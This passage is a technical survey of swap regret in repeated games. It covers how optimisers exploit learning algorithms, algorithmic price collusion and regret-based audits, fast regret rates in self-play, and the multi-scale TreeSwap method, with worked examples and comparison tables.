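| **Top** | 0, 0.45 | −1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

The optimiser gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. Suppose it commits to playing Bottom with probability q. If q is above 1/2, the learner responds with Mid and the optimiser loses 1. If q is at most 1/2, the learner responds with Left, which gives the optimiser 0, or with Right, which gives it 2q − 1 ≤ 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

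Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500,000 rounds and then Bottom for 500,000, while the learner always plays the action with the smallest total loss so far:

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's payoff | Total losses of Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 225,000; 500,000; 250,000 |
| Next 50,000 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 275,000; 500,000; 275,000 |
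| Last 450,000 | Bottom | Right | 450,000 | 725,000; 500,000; 500,000 |

Mid is the best response throughout the second half, but its poor payoffs from the first half outweigh this until the final round. The optimiser earns 0.45 per round instead of 0. Multiplicative weights changes actions more gradually, which reduces the optimiser's earnings by only a few per cent.

The learner's total loss is 500,000, the same as if it had always played Mid or always played Right, so its external regret is 0. Its swap regret is 225,000, because playing Mid instead of Right would have saved 0.5 in each of the last 450,000 rounds.

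A mean-based learner's next action depends only on the differences between its actions' total losses, so Deng and colleagues treated these differences as a position that the optimiser steers. The best path gives the most that an optimiser with a fixed plan can guarantee against every mean-based learner. They conjectured that there is always an optimal path with at most N steps, possibly repeated on a growing scale, but left open how to compute one.

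### Low swap regret limits the optimiser's gain

Deng and colleagues also proved that an optimiser facing a learner with vanishing average swap regret earns at most V per round plus a vanishing amount. Their proof divides the regret by the smallest positive saving from replacing any action, which may shrink as T grows. Hartline gives an argument that avoids this problem.

For each action b of the learner, let n_b be the total probability that the learner puts on b over the T rounds. Let α_b be the optimiser's average play, with each round weighted by the learner's probability of b. Let r_b be the average loss that the best substitute for b would have saved against α_b. The swap regret is then Σ_b n_b r_b. The optimiser's total payoff is the sum over b of n_b times its payoff from playing α_b against b.

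1. If r_b = 0, then b is a best response to α_b, so the optimiser's payoff against b is at most V by definition.
2. If r_b > 0, then b is within r_b of a best response. The optimiser's highest possible payoff under this looser condition is the solution of a linear programme in which r_b only sets how loose the condition is. The solution is piecewise linear in r_b, so it is at most V + C r_b for some constant C that depends only on the game. Some actions are never a best response, but then r_b cannot fall below a positive minimum, and a large enough C covers them too.
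3. Adding up over all actions, the optimiser earns at most Σ_b n_b (V + C r_b) = VT + C · R_swap.

In the example, C is 2. If the learner tolerates an average regret of r for playing Right, the optimiser can play Bottom with probability 1/2 + r, which earns it 2r. The plan in the table meets the bound exactly, since the optimiser earned 450,000, twice the learner's swap regret of 225,000. With Blum and Mansour's reduction and exponential weights, the learner's swap regret over a million rounds is at most about 1,300, so no plan can earn the optimiser more than about 2,600. The reduction limits the exploitation because the copy for Right gives almost no weight to rounds in which the learner was playing Left, so Mid's early losses barely affect it.

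The constant C can be very large. Hartline gives a game in which the optimiser earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. When the optimiser plays Up, the learner earns δ less from Left than from Right. Otherwise, the learner earns the same from both. The Stackelberg value is 0 and C is 1/δ. If δ is 0.01, an average swap regret of 0.001 may let the optimiser earn 0.1 per round.

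### Is low swap regret necessary?

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved a converse. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of losses, there is a game in which an optimiser earns VT + R against it. (In the paper the gain is R/2, because payoffs there range from −1 to 1.)

The proof builds the game from the bad sequence ℓ_1, …, ℓ_T. The optimiser has one action for each round. If it plays action t and the learner plays j, the learner's loss is ℓ_t(j) and the optimiser's payoff is ℓ_t(j) − ℓ_t(F(j)), where F is the best swap function in hindsight. When the optimiser plays its actions in order, the learner faces the bad sequence and the optimiser's total payoff is R. But an optimiser who announces a mixed strategy earns at most 0, because the learner's best response j loses no more than F(j). Mansour and colleagues then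 reduce the optimiser's actions from T to 2^N, one for each vector of zeros and ones, since every loss vector is a mixture of these.

The optimiser's payoff in this game equals the learner's regret. The converse is therefore that a learner with high swap regret can be exploited in some game, but not necessarily in every game.

### Private information and profile swap regret

In a Bayesian game, the learner has private information, called its type, such as its value for the item in the auction. Low swap regret for each type separately does not always prevent exploitation. With only two possible bids, multiplicative weights has low swap regret for every value, yet the seller in the first example still earned T/3.

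The learner must therefore consider replacing whole plans, which specify an action for each type. But its play does not determine which plans it used. Suppose a buyer buys half the time whether its value is high or low. This could be an equal mixture of "always buy" and "never buy", or of "buy only with a high value" and "buy only with a low value". Replacing each plan with another gives different results for the two mixtures.

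Mansour and colleagues proposed two definitions. Polytope swap regret uses whichever mixture of plans gives the learner the least regret. If polytope swap regret is low, the optimiser earns at most V per round plus a vanishing amount. Linear swap regret allows only replacements that are linear functions of the learner's overall behaviour, so the choice of mixture does not matter. If linear swap regret is high, some optimiser can earn substantially more than V, but keeping it low does not guarantee that this is prevented. Neither definition was known to be both necessary and sufficient for limiting the optimiser to about V per round.

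Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found a definition that is both. They consider polytope games, in which each player chooses a point in a polytope (a many-dimensional shape with flat faces), and payoffs are linear in each player's choice. Bayesian games are one example, and games with several moves, such as poker, are another. Let x_t be the learner's choice in round t and y_t the optimiser's. The average of the products of their coordinates over all rounds is a record of play that determines both players' average payoffs. To calculate profile swap regret:

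1. Write the record as a weighted average of the records of single pairs (x, y), which need not be pairs that the players chose.
2. For each pair, calculate how much the learner would save by playing a best response to y instead of x.
3. Average the savings using the same weights, choose the decomposition for which this average is smallest, and multiply by T.

In an ordinary game, the smallest average comes from grouping the rounds by the learner's action, and the result is the usual swap regret.

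Profile swap regret is low exactly when no optimiser can manipulate the learner, whatever the optimiser's payoffs are. If it is zero, the record is a mixture of pairs in which the learner plays a best response. V is the most the optimiser can earn from any such pair, so it earns at most V on average. For the converse, the records with zero profile swap regret form a convex set, so a plane separates this set from any record outside it. The plane defines payoffs under which an optimiser would earn more than V from that record.

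The equivalence assumes that the learner sees the optimiser's choices. A learner that sees only its own losses needs low polytope swap regret, a stronger condition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, but that efficient algorithms can still keep it low. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler efficient algorithm.

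The link with correlated equilibrium is weaker in polytope games. In an ordinary game, a mediator can use private recommendations to bring about any outcome that players with low swap regret reach. In some polytope games, players with low profile swap regret can reach outcomes that no mediator could recommend to all of them at once.

### What the learner gains

All these guarantees limit the optimiser's payoff, which can rise with little effect on the learner's. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, the learner's average loss was 0.5 under manipulation, compared with between 0.45 and 0.5 when the optimiser commits to one of its best strategies. Manipulation therefore increased the learner's loss by at most 0.05 per round, while the optimiser gained an extra 0.45.

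Low swap regret can harm the learner, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have played the same way whatever the learner did. Suppose the two play a prisoner's dilemma in which each loses 0.3 if both cooperate and 0.7 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator loses 0 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting saves the learner 0.3 whatever the opponent does, so a learner with low swap regret nearly always defects. The opponent's best response is to defect too, and both lose about 0.7 per round. If the learner instead copies the opponent's last move, the opponent's best policy is to cooperate, and both lose 0.3. This learner's swap regret is 0.3 per round, since defecting against the same cooperative moves would have reduced its loss to 0.

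Copying loses 0.3 per round against an optimiser who prefers to cooperate whatever the learner does, while defecting loses 0. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that such trade-offs are unavoidable. Algorithms with low profile swap regret are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm does better in the long run against every possible optimiser. Some standard low-external-regret algorithms are not Pareto-optimal even in ordinary games.

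### Sellers that learn their prices

US law has long tried to keep prices fair by banning secret agreements between competitors, but such bans do little when prices rise because each seller runs its own learning algorithm (Quanta Magazine, *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025). Economists have usually held that prices stay high among competing sellers only if sellers threaten to punish price cuts or some seller fails to maximise profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that neither is necessary.

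In their basic model, two sellers with no costs set prices up to 1, and buyers always choose the cheaper one. The monopoly price is 1, and competition should push prices close to 0. What happens depends on the pair of algorithms:

| First seller | Second seller | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Low swap regret | Low swap regret | Competitive |
| Mean-based, low external regret | Mean-based, low external regret | Competitive |
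| Other low external regret | Other low external regret | Competitive or high |
| Any low external regret, including low swap regret | Any policy that earns at least as much as a suitable random price | A constant fraction of the monopoly price |

The second row may not hold in more complex markets. The last row also holds in a model where the more expensive seller keeps some of its customers.

High prices can arise without threats. Suppose the second seller draws its price at random from a fixed distribution, charging at least p with probability 0.368/p for every p between 0.368 and 1. A learner that charges any such p sells with probability 0.368/p, so it earns 0.368 on average. A tiny change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best response. The learner then sells in 37% of rounds at almost 1, and the second seller sells in the other 63% at an average price of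 0.58. Each earns about 0.368 per round, so buyers pay 0.74 on average. This is 2/e of the monopoly price, the fraction that the 2024 paper reports from numerical calculations, although the constants in its theorems are smaller.

The second seller never reacts to the learner, so it cannot be threatening the learner. If the learner has low swap regret, the two algorithms also form a Nash equilibrium, because the learner is already playing a best response and the second seller cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value, which is 0.368 here. The learner is not being manipulated, but buyers still pay high prices because prices are high in the Stackelberg outcome.

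### Auditing sellers' regret

Hartline and co-authors propose that regulators treat a seller as competitive if its average swap regret vanishes. Any seller can meet this standard on its own, and a regulator can check it from sales data without seeing the seller's code. Sellers may use private information about demand, since low swap regret only requires them to make full use of the information their changing prices reveal.

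In the example above, the learner would pass such an audit. The second seller would fail, because the second seller could have earned almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less than the learner. The audit therefore protects buyers only if every seller has to pass it. It cannot distinguish a seller who strategically keeps prices high from one who sets bad prices, but neither is competing under this definition.

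The regulator does not know a seller's costs, so the test uses the cost at which the observed prices show the least regret. With high probability, it passes sellers whose average regret is at most r and fails those whose regret exceeds 2r. The number of rounds it needs is of order

(k P / (a r))² log(k/d)

where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, a the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price, and d the probability of error. With 10 prices up to 1, each tried at least 1% of the time, and r = 0.05, the squared term alone is 400 million. Later work by Hartline and co-authors drops the requirements of a known list of prices and a minimum probability for each.

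Choosing the most favourable cost also lets some sellers pass who should fail. In simulations with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, prices sometimes settled above the competitive level but looked like those of a competitive seller with higher costs. A test for external regret would be even weaker, because it would pass sellers whom a rival can manipulate into setting prices that are worse for buyers.

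## Faster rates when every player learns, 2020–2026

Lower bounds of order √T rely on losses that the learner cannot predict, such as coin flips. Losses are more predictable when every player in a fixed game runs a learning algorithm, because a player's loss from an action depends only on what the others do, and the others change their probabilities gradually. The loss vector in round t is therefore close to the one in round t − 1, and a player who uses the last vector as a forecast can have far less regret than √T.

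The fast algorithms all assume that n players, with at most N actions each, run the same algorithm. After each round, a player sees the expected loss of each of its actions given the others' probabilities, so the feedback doesn't depend on which actions the others happen to draw. The algorithms are uncoupled, meaning that no player knows the others' losses. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games*, point out that a central computer can find an ε-correlated equilibrium of many games in time that grows only with log(1/ε). But players in a repeated game are unlikely to run such a computation together.

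### Using the last loss vector as a forecast

Exponential weights plays action i with probability proportional to e^(−ηL(i)), where L(i) is the action's total loss so far. The optimistic version adds the last round's loss a second time, as a guess at the next one. In the following round it replaces that guess with the true loss, which also becomes the new guess. Suppose η is 0.5 and two actions have total losses of 10 and 10.2, including last-round losses of 0.3 and 0.5. Exponential weights plays the first action with probability 0.525, and the optimistic version plays it with probability 0.55.

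Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire showed in 2015 how this changes the regret bound. Let D_t be the largest change in any action's loss between rounds t − 1 and t, and M_t the total change in the player's own probabilities. For some constants a and b,

R_ext ≤ (ln N)/η + aη Σ_t D_t² − (b/η) Σ_t M_t²

The bound for ordinary multiplicative weights has ηT as its second term. Here the sum of squared forecast errors replaces T, and the third term lowers the bound for a player whose strategy changes a lot between rounds.

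In self-play, each player's probabilities change by an amount of order η per round, so D_t is at most of order nη. The middle term is then of order n²η³T. With η = 1/(√n T^(1/4)), every player's external regret is of order √n T^(1/4) log N.

Using the third term as well gives a stronger bound, but only on the players' combined regret. When η is of order 1/n, the movement subtracted from the players' bounds covers the forecast errors it causes, and the sum of all the external regrets stays below a constant. But external regret can be negative, as it was for the two drivers who kept stalling in Chicken, so one player may have a regret of 1,000 while another has −1,000. In two-player constant-sum games the two regrets always add up to at least zero, and for these games Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim had already found a rate of order log T in 2011.

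### Slow advice and sudden jumps in play

Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, proved the first fast rate for swap regret. When every player runs Blum and Mansour's reduction with optimistic copies, each player's swap regret is of order √n (N log N)^(3/4) T^(1/4). Setting this equal to εT gives an ε-correlated equilibrium after about n^(2/3) N log N/ε^(4/3) rounds. The reduction's bound against arbitrary opponents gives about N log N/ε² rounds, so the new rate is better when there are fewer than about 1/ε players.

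The difficulty lies in the stationary distribution. Suppose copy 1 moves to action 2 with probability 0.001, and copy 2 moves to action 1 with probability 0.001. The player then plays each action with probability 0.5. If copy 1 raises its probability to 0.0011, the player's probability of action 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.476. The change in the player's probability is about 240 times larger than the change in copy 1's, and every opponent has to forecast the player's change.

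The relative change in copy 1's advice was 10%, and small relative changes do keep the stationary distribution stable. A formula called the Markov chain tree theorem shows why. With three actions, the probability of A is proportional to

Q(B,A)Q(C,A) + Q(B,C)Q(C,A) + Q(C,B)Q(B,A)

Each product corresponds to a tree of moves that leads from the other two actions to A. If every entry of Q changes by at most 1%, each product changes by at most about 2%, and the probability of A by at most about 4%. With N actions, each tree has N − 1 moves, so this bound grows only roughly in proportion to N.

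In 2021 Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich brought external regret in self-play down to order n log N log⁴T. They showed that the losses are much smoother than the T^(1/4) argument assumes. The changes are small, the changes in the changes are smaller still, and this continues up to differences of order about log T. Anagnostides and colleagues extended the method to swap regret in two ways:

- With Blum and Mansour's reduction, they obtained a bound of order nN⁴ log N log⁴T.
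- With Stoltz and Lugosi's conversion, which treats each single replacement as an expert, they obtained an internal regret of order n log N log⁴T. Swap regret is at most N times larger, so it is of order nN log N log⁴T.

The second proof also uses the trees. Exponential weights gives each replacement a weight exponential in its past losses, so the product of the weights along a tree is exponential in the tree's total loss. The player therefore behaves as if it were running an external-regret algorithm on the set of all trees, and the existing smoothness argument applies to that algorithm. The trees appear only in the proof, so the player never has to list them.

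### Bounding the total movement of play

*Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) replaced the smoothness argument with a much shorter one. It relies on the fact that swap regret, unlike external regret, is never negative, because the function F may leave every action unchanged.

They use Blum and Mansour's reduction, but each copy chooses its distribution q by minimising

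η × (expected total loss, with the last loss counted twice) − Σ_j ln q(j)

The last sum is the log barrier. It grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, which pushes the copies away from very small probabilities. It also makes the regret bound measure movement by squaring relative changes. A step from 0.001 to 0.0011 counts as 0.01, whereas the 2015 bound would count it as 0.00000001. The movement of the stationary distribution depends on relative changes in the copies' advice, so the subtracted term is now large enough to cover M_t, the movement of actual play.

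Adding up the copies' bounds gives, for losses between 0 and 1 and a small enough η,

R_swap ≤ 2N² ln T/η + 4η Σ_t D_t² − (1/(2048Nη)) Σ_t M_t²

The ln T factor comes from the barrier, which is infinite at any distribution that puts all its weight on one action. The proof therefore compares each copy with a distribution that keeps a weight of about 1/T on every action, where the barrier is about N ln T.

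The rest of the proof takes four steps:

1. A player's losses change by no more than the total movement of the other players, so D_t² is at most n − 1 times the sum of the others' M_t².
2. Add the bounds for all n players. With η = 1/(128(n − 1)√N), the positive movement terms use up at most half of the negative ones.
3. The swap regrets on the left add up to at least zero. The remaining negative term therefore cannot exceed the first term, which means that the squared movements of all players over all rounds add up to at most 8192 nN³ ln T.
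4. Put this total back into one player's bound. Each player's swap regret is at most 256(2n − 1)N^(5/2) ln T.

Average swap regret thus falls below ε after about nN^(5/2)/ε rounds, up to a logarithm.

Slow movement does not mean that play settles down. If M_t were 1/√t, the squared movements would add up to only about ln T, while the total distance travelled would grow like √T. Fictitious play cycles forever in Shapley's game. In a variant of that game, Anagnostides and colleagues found that their players also appear to cycle, at a diminishing speed, and to stay far from a Nash equilibrium.

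### Opponents who do not follow the algorithm

A constant step size is risky against an adversary, whose losses may jump in every round, so each player in the 2022 algorithm tracks how much its losses change. If everyone follows the algorithm, the squared changes in a player's losses sum to order log t after t rounds. A player who sees more variation than that knows that someone has deviated, and switches to Blum and Mansour's reduction with multiplicative weights and a step size of order 1/√T. The player's swap regret is then at most the self-play bound plus 2√(TN ln N) + 2, whatever the others do.

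This safeguard gives up the fast rate after any large enough deviation. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) studies players who deviate from the algorithm to a limited extent. Its regret bound is still of order nN^(5/2) log T under full cooperation, and deviations add only a term that grows as the square root of their total size.

Both methods need the range of the losses in advance to set η. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this requirement, but its algorithm adds a further factor of √n to the bound and loses the square-root protection against departures.

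### External regret that does not grow with T

Until 2026, every bound on individual regret in general games grew with T. By 2022 the bound on external regret had fallen to order log T, but with an added factor of N, which Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina replaced with log²N in 2025. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) then removed the dependence on T in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*.

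Liu and colleagues improved the forecast of each action's next loss. Suppose an action's last three losses were 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45, and the next is 0.49. Repeating the last loss gives an error of 0.04. Extending the last step gives 0.48, an error of 0.01, and allowing for the growth of the steps as well gives exactly 0.49. Higher-order forecasts like these can be much more accurate when play is smooth, but they magnify oscillations by a factor of up to 2ⁿ at order n. Liu and colleagues use order n for n players and build the forecast from moving averages, which limits this factor to e. They also apply the non-negativity argument to external regret by counting only its positive part, which they treat as the regret of a player with a slightly larger set of strategies.

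Other constant bounds followed within weeks. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Result | External regret in self-play |
|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and co-authors, 2015 | √n log N · T^(1/4) |
| Chen and Peng, 2020, two players | (log N)^(5/6) T^(1/6) |
| Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021 | n log N log⁴T |
| Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025 | n log²N log T |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | n²¹ log⁴N |
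| Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* | n³ log²N |
| Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* | √n log N |

With the last bound, play reaches an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium in about √n log N/ε rounds, compared with log N/ε² against arbitrary opponents.

These algorithms all modify the simple optimistic update. Ha (2026) proved in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that the unmodified algorithm with a small constant step size also has regret independent of T. The proof uses a theorem that guarantees a finite constant without giving its size, so the dependence on n and N remained unknown.

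That constant can be enormous. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that with three or more players, enough actions and a small constant step size, the regret can be exponential in nN. If the exponent were exactly nN, three players with 20 actions could reach a regret of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Regret cannot exceed T, so the constant bound would be trivial for games with fewer rounds than that. Ha's earlier bound, of order √n log N log T with a step size tuned to T, is far more useful for those games. For two players, however, Dagan and colleagues found a step size that keeps the regret at order N log N.

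Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, avoid the exponential constant by having each player reduce its step size when its total loss is far below that of every fixed action. This prevents the player's regret, measured relative to its step size, from becoming so negative that it offsets another player's positive regret. Every player's external regret is at most 5120√n ln N. Ha and Luo developed the algorithm in discussions with ChatGPT 6 Pro, which also wrote the first proof of this bound.

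### Swap regret that does not grow with T

Swap regret bounds improved in the same way in 2026. Tsuchiya's *Sublogarithmic Swap Regret in Multiplayer General-Sum Games via Hybrid Regularization* keeps Blum and Mansour's reduction but changes the regulariser. Ha gives its bound as nN²√(log N log T). Mai's *Constant Swap Regret in General-Sum Games via Two-Scale Higher-Order Optimism* removes the dependence on T. Pollatos and Marchesi's *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) doesn't give exponents for Mai's bound but lists it as polynomial in n and N, so its constant is not exponential in either. Tsuchiya's and Mai's bounds both assume that all players follow the algorithm and see their full expected loss vectors.

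The √(log T) factor matters less than the exponent of N, since √(ln T) is only about 5.3 after a trillion rounds. With ten actions, a bound that was constant in T but contained N³ instead of N² would still be larger than Tsuchiya's at that point, if the other factors were equal.

The next table gives the number of rounds needed to reach an ε-correlated equilibrium, leaving out constants. The example has two players, ten actions and ε = 0.001.

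| Result | Swap regret | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour, any opponents | √(TN log N) | N log N/ε² | 23 million |
| Chen and Peng, 2020 | √n (N log N)^(3/4) T^(1/4) | n^(2/3) N log N/ε^(4/3) | 370,000 |
| Anagnostides and colleagues, 2021, one copy per action | nN⁴ log N log⁴T | nN⁴ log N log⁴T/ε | 45 trillion |
| Anagnostides and colleagues, 2021, replacements as experts | nN log N log⁴T | nN log N log⁴T/ε | 14 billion |
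| Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022 | nN^(5/2) log T | nN^(5/2) log T/ε | 10 million |
| Tsuchiya, 2026 | nN²√(log N log T) | nN²√(log N log T)/ε | 1.1 million |
| Mai, 2026 | polynomial in n and N | the same, divided by ε | |

In the example, the oldest fast rate gives the smallest number. Its dependence on ε is worse than that of the later rates, but its dependence on N is much better, and Tsuchiya's bound gives a smaller number only when ε is below about 0.00002. When N is large and ε is moderate, even the ordinary √T bound can be the best. The 2022 rate improves on the √T bound only if ε is below roughly log N/(nN^(3/2)), which is about 0.002 for two players and 100 actions.

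The large constants delay the benefit further. With two players and ten actions, the 2022 theorem bounds each player's swap regret by about 243,000 ln T. This is lower than the best bound for Blum and Mansour's reduction only after about four trillion rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, so the algorithm may do much better in practice than this comparison suggests.

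## Low swap regret in polylogarithmically many rounds, 2023–2024

Blum and Mansour's reduction needs about N log N/ε² rounds because it runs one copy of an external-regret algorithm for each of the N actions. In October 2023, Peng and Rubinstein and, independently, Dagan and colleagues found algorithms that instead run one copy for each of several time scales, with the number of time scales depending only on ε. They proved that for any fixed ε, these algorithms bring average swap regret down to ε in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log N. This answered the question Blum and Mansour had left open. But the power is proportional to 1/ε, so the improvement appears only when N is enormous or ε is large.

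### One copy for each time scale

The learner fixes a block length H and a number of copies K, and the game lasts T = H^K rounds. Every copy runs multiplicative weights on all N actions, at its own speed:

- Copy 1 updates after every round and restarts with equal weights every H rounds.
- Copy 2 updates every H rounds, using the total losses of those H rounds, and restarts every H² rounds.
- In general, copy k updates every H^(k−1) rounds and restarts every H^k rounds.

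Each copy therefore uses H distributions between restarts, and the slowest copy never restarts. In every round the learner plays the unweighted average of the K copies' current distributions.

With H = 3 and K = 2, the game lasts nine rounds. The table lists the earlier rounds whose losses determine each copy's current distribution.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
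| Copy 1 | none | 1 | 1–2 | none | 4 | 4–5 | none | 7 | 7–8 |
| Copy 2 | none | none | none | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |

In round 6, the learner gives half its probability to copy 1, which uses only rounds 4 and 5, and half to copy 2, which uses only rounds 1 to 3.

### Why the regrets cancel

When the game is divided into blocks of H^k rounds, B_k is the total loss from playing the best single action in each block, chosen in hindsight. B_0 is the loss when the action can change every round, and B_K is the loss of the best single action for the whole game. Longer blocks allow fewer changes of action, so B_0 ≤ B_1 ≤ … ≤ B_K.

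Here is an example with three actions over the same nine rounds:

| Action | Losses in rounds 1–3 | Losses in rounds 4–6 | Losses in rounds 7–9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 7 |

In every round some action loses 0, so B_0 = 0. The best actions for the three blocks are A, B and C, and each loses 1 in its block, so B_1 = 3. The best single action over all the rounds is A, which loses 5, so B_2 = 5.

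Let L_k be the total loss that copy k's distributions would have had on their own, and let δ be the average external regret of the base algorithm after H updates. The proof needs two facts about each copy:

1. Between restarts, copy k runs an external-regret algorithm for H updates, which cover a block of H^k rounds. Its loss in that block is therefore close to that of the best single action for the block. Adding up the blocks gives L_k ≤ B_k + δT.
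2. Copy k uses the same distribution for H^(k−1) rounds at a time. In such a stretch, a swap function F turns this distribution into another one that also stays fixed, and no fixed distribution can lose less than the best single action for the stretch. After any swap, copy k therefore still loses at least B_(k−1).

Together these facts mean that F saves copy k at most B_k − B_(k−1) + δT. In the example, the limit is 3 for copy 1 and 2 for copy 2, plus the external regret. The learner plays the average of the copies, so its own saving is the average of theirs, and all the intermediate terms cancel:

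R_swap ≤ (1/K) Σ_k (B_k − B_(k−1)) + δT = (B_K − B_0)/K + δT ≤ T/K + δT

The average swap regret is therefore at most 1/K + δ.

An adversary can cause large regret for one copy by changing the best action at the rate that is worst for that copy. For example, suppose one action has the smallest loss in all H rounds of a block, and a different action does in the next block. Then B_1 = B_0, so copy 1's regret is at most δT, while copy 2's may be large. But the differences B_k − B_(k−1) add up to at most T, so they cannot all be large, and their average over the K copies is at most T/K.

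Peng and Rubinstein prove the same bound by induction, going from K copies to 2K at each step. They treat H^K rounds as one long round. The first K copies work within the long rounds and the other K work across them.

The proof doesn't require F to be the same in every block, so the bound would still hold if each copy replaced its actions differently whenever its distribution changed. The bound also holds for every sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary who sees the learner's current distribution.

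The proof requires the learner to be scored on its distributions, not on the actions it draws. Copy 2's draws vary within a block even though its distribution does not. If the score used the draws, F could send those from different rounds to different substitutes, which might together lose less than any single action. The proof therefore does not affect Ito's lower bound for realised actions.

### TreeSwap

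The argument uses nothing specific to multiplicative weights, so Dagan and colleagues state their algorithm, TreeSwap, as a general reduction. It turns any algorithm with average external regret δ after H rounds into one with average swap regret at most δ + 1/K after H^K rounds, for any number of actions N.

The name comes from arranging the runs of the base algorithm in a tree where each run has H children. In the nine-round example, the root is copy 2's single run, its three children are the three runs of copy 1, and the nine leaves are the rounds. In each round, the learner averages the distributions on the path from the root to the current leaf. If T lies between H^(K−1) and H^K, the last run at each level may end before completing its H updates, and the bound becomes δ + 3/K.

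The conversions of Stoltz and Lugosi and of Blum and Mansour both find a stationary distribution in every round. TreeSwap only averages, so its rounds take much less computation. Copy k updates once every H^(k−1) rounds, so the copies together make at most T(1 + 1/H + 1/H² + …) updates, which is at most 2T. The learner keeps one running total of all losses, and each copy stores the value of that total at its last update. Subtracting the stored value from the current total gives the losses since then, so an update takes on the order of N operations. The memory needed is of order N/ε, compared with N² for N copies.

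### The number of rounds

Peng and Rubinstein use K = 2/ε copies and H = 16 ln N/ε². With the external-regret bound 2√(H ln N), this makes both 1/K and δ equal to ε/2, and the number of rounds is

T = (16 ln N/ε²)^(2/ε)

The corresponding number of rounds for Blum and Mansour's reduction is N ln N/(2ε²). Halving ε quadruples this number but more than squares the new one.

Better constants reduce T considerably. The last column of the table uses the sharper external-regret bound √((H/2) ln N) and the number of copies that minimises T. For ε = 1/2, these choices give three copies and H = 18 ln N.

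| Actions | ε | Blum and Mansour | Multi-scale, published constants | Multi-scale, best constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1/2 | 28 million | 610 billion | 15 million |
| 10¹² | 1/2 | 55 trillion | 9.8 trillion | 120 million |
| 10⁶ | 1/4 | 110 million | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10⁶ | 0.1 | 690 million | 8 × 10⁸⁶ | 6 × 10⁵² |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁴ | 2 × 10¹¹¹ | 3 × 10⁶⁷ |

For ε = 1/2, the new method needs fewer rounds once there are more than about 140 billion actions with the published constants, or about 500,000 with the best constants. But ε = 1/2 is a weak guarantee. Swap regret cannot exceed the learner's own loss, so any learner that loses at most 1/2 per round satisfies it.

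For ε = 0.1, even the best constants give an advantage only above about 10⁶¹ actions, where both methods need more than 10⁶⁴ rounds. Dagan and colleagues give the general condition that ε must be well above log log N/log N, because (log N)^(1/ε) is smaller than N only if ε exceeds this ratio. The ratio is about 0.19 for a million actions and about 0.02 for 10¹⁰⁰ actions.

*Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) describes the trade-off as a much better dependence on the number of actions in exchange for a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε. Both 2023 papers also proved lower bounds showing that some such trade-off is unavoidable. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) still lists both rates, about N/ε² and about (log N)^(1/ε), as the known bounds for N actions.

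Blum and Mansour's reduction therefore remains the better choice for a learner with a few thousand actions who wants an average regret of 0.1 or less. The new method is more attractive when the action set is very large and rough accuracy is enough, mainly because each round takes little computation. With a million actions and ε = 1/2, its best-tuned version takes on the order of 10¹³ operations in total. Blum and Mansour's reduction needs at least 10¹² operations per round just to update its copies, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ in total.

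### Finding an equilibrium with few queries

If all players in a game run the new algorithm, their record of play is an ε-correlated equilibrium after polylogarithmically many rounds. The fast self-play algorithms do not achieve this, because their bounds require at least on the order of N rounds. The record must be built from the players' distributions rather than from the actions they draw, because there are too few draws when T is much smaller than N.

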